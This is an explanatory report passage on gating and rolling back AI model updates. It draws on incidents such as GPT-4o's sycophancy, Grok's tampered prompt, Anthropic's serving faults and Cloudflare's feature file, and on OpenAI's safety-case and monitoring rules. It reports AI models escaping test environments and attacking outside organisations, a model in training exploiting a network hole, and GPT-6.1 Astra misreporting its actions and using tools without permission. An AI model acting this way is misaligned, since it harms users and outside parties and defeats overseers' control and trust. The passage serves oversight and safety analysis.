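Uber also scores each family of models on whether it has recent offline evaluation, shadow running, code tests, and monitoring, so a model with weak tests could still score well. Uber reports that it now finds regressions within hours, when they once lasted for days. It doesn't report how many bad candidates its checks caught or missed, so outsiders can't estimate the false acceptance rate.

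### What a small trial can miss

Suppose an update to the assistant causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 requests, and its supplier tests the update on 10,000 requests. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in the test is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After full release, a service that handles a million requests a day would cause about 100 such harms daily.

| Requests in the trial | Chance that the harm never appears |
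|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 46,000 | 1% |

These figures assume that someone recognises every harm. If users report only one in ten harms, a 10,000-request trial has a 90% chance of producing no reports, and the supplier would need about 300,000 requests to reduce that chance to 5%.

Detecting a harm is harder still if the current version sometimes causes it too. The supplier would need about 185,000 requests on each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 at the 5% significance level. Trial users may also differ from other users. A trial on one day ward would miss a fault that appears only in intensive care.

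A small trial is therefore better at limiting the damage from a bad update than at showing that an update is good. If the hospital uses the candidate on only one ward for a week, patients on the other wards are safe from its mistakes that week, even if staff notice few of the mistakes.

### Four updates that caused trouble

#### Good scores outweighed the testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that together they may have made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes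 the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI checked the update with stored tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a trial with a small number of users. The stored test results looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

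OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. The user trial was also poor evidence that the training had worked as intended, because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both the training and the trial.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. It also said that testers' judgement that a model behaves badly could now block a launch, even when the measured results look good. This change is probably the most valuable, since a test for sycophancy will not catch the next unexpected problem. It could also block good updates, because some testers will dislike almost any change in tone. The hospital could let an uneasy radiologist hold the March classifier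 for review, without treating the objection as a final rejection.

#### A prompt change that avoided review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok assistant that answers posts on X. xAI called this an unauthorised modification in a statement that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reproduces in part. Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

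Whoever made this change bypassed the review, so no check wrongly approved it. xAI did not name the person or explain how the bypass worked. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company had already blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February. Two bypasses in about three months suggest that the review depended on employees choosing to follow it.

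xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. Publication helps outsiders to notice an odd instruction, but it can't prove that the published prompt is the one in use. A stronger control would be for the server to refuse any prompt whose hash does not match one that reviewers have approved. The hospital could protect the assistant's page of rules in the same way.

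Grok's answers also cast doubt on the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the May 14 change was the cause. With a log of which prompt produced each answer, the company could have settled the question quickly.

#### Faults too small for the benchmarks

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in the software that runs the models:

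- From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour.
- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
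- Late in August, engineers rewrote the code that selects the model's next word. They removed a workaround from December 2024 because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault, which could make the model drop the most likely next word.

The third fault resembles the masked deletions that So and colleagues studied, in that nobody knew the workaround was protecting against a second problem. In this case, though, the second problem already existed, so removing the workaround did harm immediately.

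Before release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As a rough example, a fault that affects 0.8% of answers and turns a quarter of those from right to wrong lowers a benchmark score by 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so a drop that small is hard to detect.

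The affected requests were also unevenly spread. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others and the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the investigation harder but would be a poor reason to drop the rules.

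Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) announced on September 12 that engineers had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and added a check for unexpected characters. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, which could catch a routing fault that tests on a separate server would miss. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the word-selection fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well. This was sensible, because failing to reproduce an intermittent fault is weak evidence that it is absent.

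#### A bad input file with nothing to fall back on

Cloudflare carries and protects web traffic for other companies. One of its machine-learning models scores each request for signs that it came from a bot. Cloudflare regenerates the model's feature file every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly.

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds a feature file to return duplicate rows. The file grew from about 60 features to more than 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The software that read the file had a limit of 200, and this check caught the bad file. But the newer version of the traffic software crashed when the check failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. When a gate rejects a new version, it has to keep the current one running, which did not happen here.

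For customers on the older version, the model kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. This is closer to what could happen at the hospital, where a damaged feature file might leave the classifier running but with wrong scores.

Cloudflare had introduced the database change gradually, but it sent each new feature file across its whole network at once. The gradual change made the problem harder to diagnose. Only some parts of the database produced bad files at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare took about three hours to put back a good file and restore most traffic.

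The company's follow-up list includes checking its own files as strictly as files from customers, adding more switches that turn a feature off everywhere, and reviewing how each module fails. It doesn't mention trying each feature file on a few machines first. Even a one-minute trial would probably have caught this crash, and would have delayed the response to new bots by only a minute. To catch silent errors, the trial should also score some known requests and compare the scores with the expected ones.

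### Gates before training and internal use

A release gate is enough only if a candidate can do little harm before release, which is no longer a safe assumption for the most capable AI agents. In July 2026, during tests meant to show whether they were safe, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a republished New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. This account comes from unnamed employees and messages the newspaper saw. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously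 but needs to move faster. As with GPT-4o, people noticed a problem but could not stop the process.

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes a new rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security limits. Staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An update gate should also default to stopping when there is uncertainty. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

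#### A rejected model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

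This is the clearest public example of a developer rejecting a candidate because its behaviour was worse than the incumbent's. It is good evidence that OpenAI's process could stop a planned release. The quoted passages include no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how large the regression was or whether OpenAI had set a limit in advance. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further, and any resulting version should go through the full set of tests again.

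#### Safety cases for training runs

Also in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should not continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard.

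The guidelines would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well OpenAI can contain the model, and how well it can monitor it. In outline, the approval process works like this:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
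4. If nobody answers a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI pauses every run that the problem affects.

These details come from a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. Records of the agents' actions would go into storage that nobody can edit.

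The written dissent is useful, and the hospital could copy it with very little effort. The vetoes offer less protection than they seem to, because all three leaders work for the company and may feel the same pressure to release on time. The guidelines apply only to training, so they would not require a safety case for a later change to a prompt or a memory feature.

#### Developments since October

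On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly filled that gap. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. This followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training found a hole in the network restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also built a central control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command.

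Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, signed agreements on November 16 to assess models inside OpenAI. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The terms quoted there also give the assessors no power to block a release.

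OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before passing a series of shared capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or what would count as passing. Shared rules could reduce the pressure to hurry, because a company that stopped to fix a problem would be less likely to fall behind.

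### Update opacity

Even a good update can confuse the people who use the system. A radiologist may notice in March that the classifier misses a hairline fracture much like one it flagged in February, and have no way to find out why. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine this problem in *Update Opacity*. The term describes cases where expert users can't explain why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

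Radiologists at the hospital could miss a change to the definition of "urgent" for several reasons. The training team may have kept no record of the change, recorded it in a file that radiologists can't open, or sent them a 60-page validation report that nobody can read during a night shift. In the last case, the hospital has technically disclosed everything, but the radiologist is no better informed.

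Hatherley's earlier work also describes differences between copies of a system at the same moment, and Anthropic's routing fault produced something similar. Two people could send Sonnet 4 the same question at the same time and get answers of different quality because their requests had gone to different servers, and neither could have known this.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose to users. Announcing every change would bury the important ones, and announcing none would leave users relying on habits that no longer fit the system. Stopping all updates would let the system fall out of date. Under their proposal, the developer tracks several aspects of the system's trustworthiness, and changes outside the acceptable range are escalated. Within that range, users hear about a change only if it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the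 system. Different groups can have different thresholds.

For instance, the hospital might tell radiologists whenever the detection rate for any type of finding changes by more than 10 percentage points. The new definition of "urgent" barely changed overall sensitivity, but it cut detection of hairline fractures from 75% to zero. One sentence at the top of the reading screen would be enough to warn radiologists to look for these fractures themselves.

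The main difficulty is choosing the thresholds. With only 20 hairline fractures in the test set, three cases change the detection rate by 15 points, so chance would often trigger a notice. The hospital would need more examples of rare findings or a higher threshold for them. A notice also describes a general change, so it may not explain the system's output for a particular X-ray. Ferrario and Hatherley ask only for enough understanding to act sensibly on the difference, not for a full causal explanation.

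### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old version is often slow and can cause new problems. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return everyone to the earlier GPT-4o because it wanted to avoid causing further problems. The night before, it had made a hurried update to the system prompt to reduce the harm in the meantime. At Cloudflare, restoring the good file let through a backlog of login attempts all at once, which overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour.

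An assistant's saved memories can outlast the model version that created them. OpenAI found that in some cases users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but it doesn't say in its report whether it removed the memories saved while the faulty version was running. Tallam's experiment suggests that such memories can preserve much of a change in behaviour, so a safe rollback should include setting aside any memories saved after the update until someone has checked them.

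Training data can pass a fault from one system to another, as copied skills can. If a later model were trained on the ratings that users gave the sycophantic GPT-4o, it could pick up the same fault, so a company needs to record which version each rating was for.

Effects outside the system may be permanent. Nobody can take back advice that a user has followed, or undo an agent's intrusion into another company's computers. The most a company can do is find the people it affected and try to repair the damage. The hospital could run the restored February classifier on every X-ray from the weeks when March was in use, and send a radiologist the ones that only February flags. If 1,500 urgent X-rays arrived in that time and 3% were negative flips, this would find about 45 patients whose X-rays had wrongly stayed in the ordinary queue.

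### How practice compares with a full gate

In the table's last column, "missing" means that the companies' accounts of these incidents and processes don't include the evidence. The companies may do more in private.

| Requirement of a full gate | Documented practice | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of update goes through it | New models get many checks. The Grok prompt change avoided review, and Cloudflare sent its feature file everywhere at once | Missing: how often companies change prompts, files or settings without testing behaviour |
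| Invariants and pass marks exist before testing | Uber sets limits on response times and error rates. OpenAI says that bad behaviour can block a launch | Missing: the pass marks for behaviour |
| The candidate faces the incumbent on the same cases | Uber runs many candidates in shadow. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra | Partial; missing: rates of negative flips |
| The candidate faces every earlier accepted version, within an error budget | None documented | Missing |
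| The candidate can't influence or recognise its tests | OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognise tests | Missing: results |
| Testers remove safeguards one at a time | None documented. Anthropic discovered what its workaround had been hiding only after removing it | Missing |
| Outsiders decide on changes of meaning | Four outside organisations now assess models at OpenAI | Missing: any power to block a change |
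| Someone other than the proposer authorises each step | OpenAI's guidelines give several senior leaders a veto over training runs | Partial; missing: how often anyone has used it |
| Release happens in stages | Uber, OpenAI and Anthropic all try updates on a small group first | Good; missing: the share of bad updates that this catches |
| Someone confirms that the accepted version is the one running | xAI publishes Grok's prompts | Missing: proof that customers can check |
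| Rollback covers memories, copied skills and outside effects | All four companies restored earlier versions or settings | Missing: what happened to memories and other descendants |
| The log includes rejected candidates | OpenAI announced one major rejection | Missing: total numbers of accepted and rejected candidates |
| Users learn about changes that matter to them | OpenAI promised to explain even subtle updates to ChatGPT | Partial; missing: whether users notice and understand the explanations |
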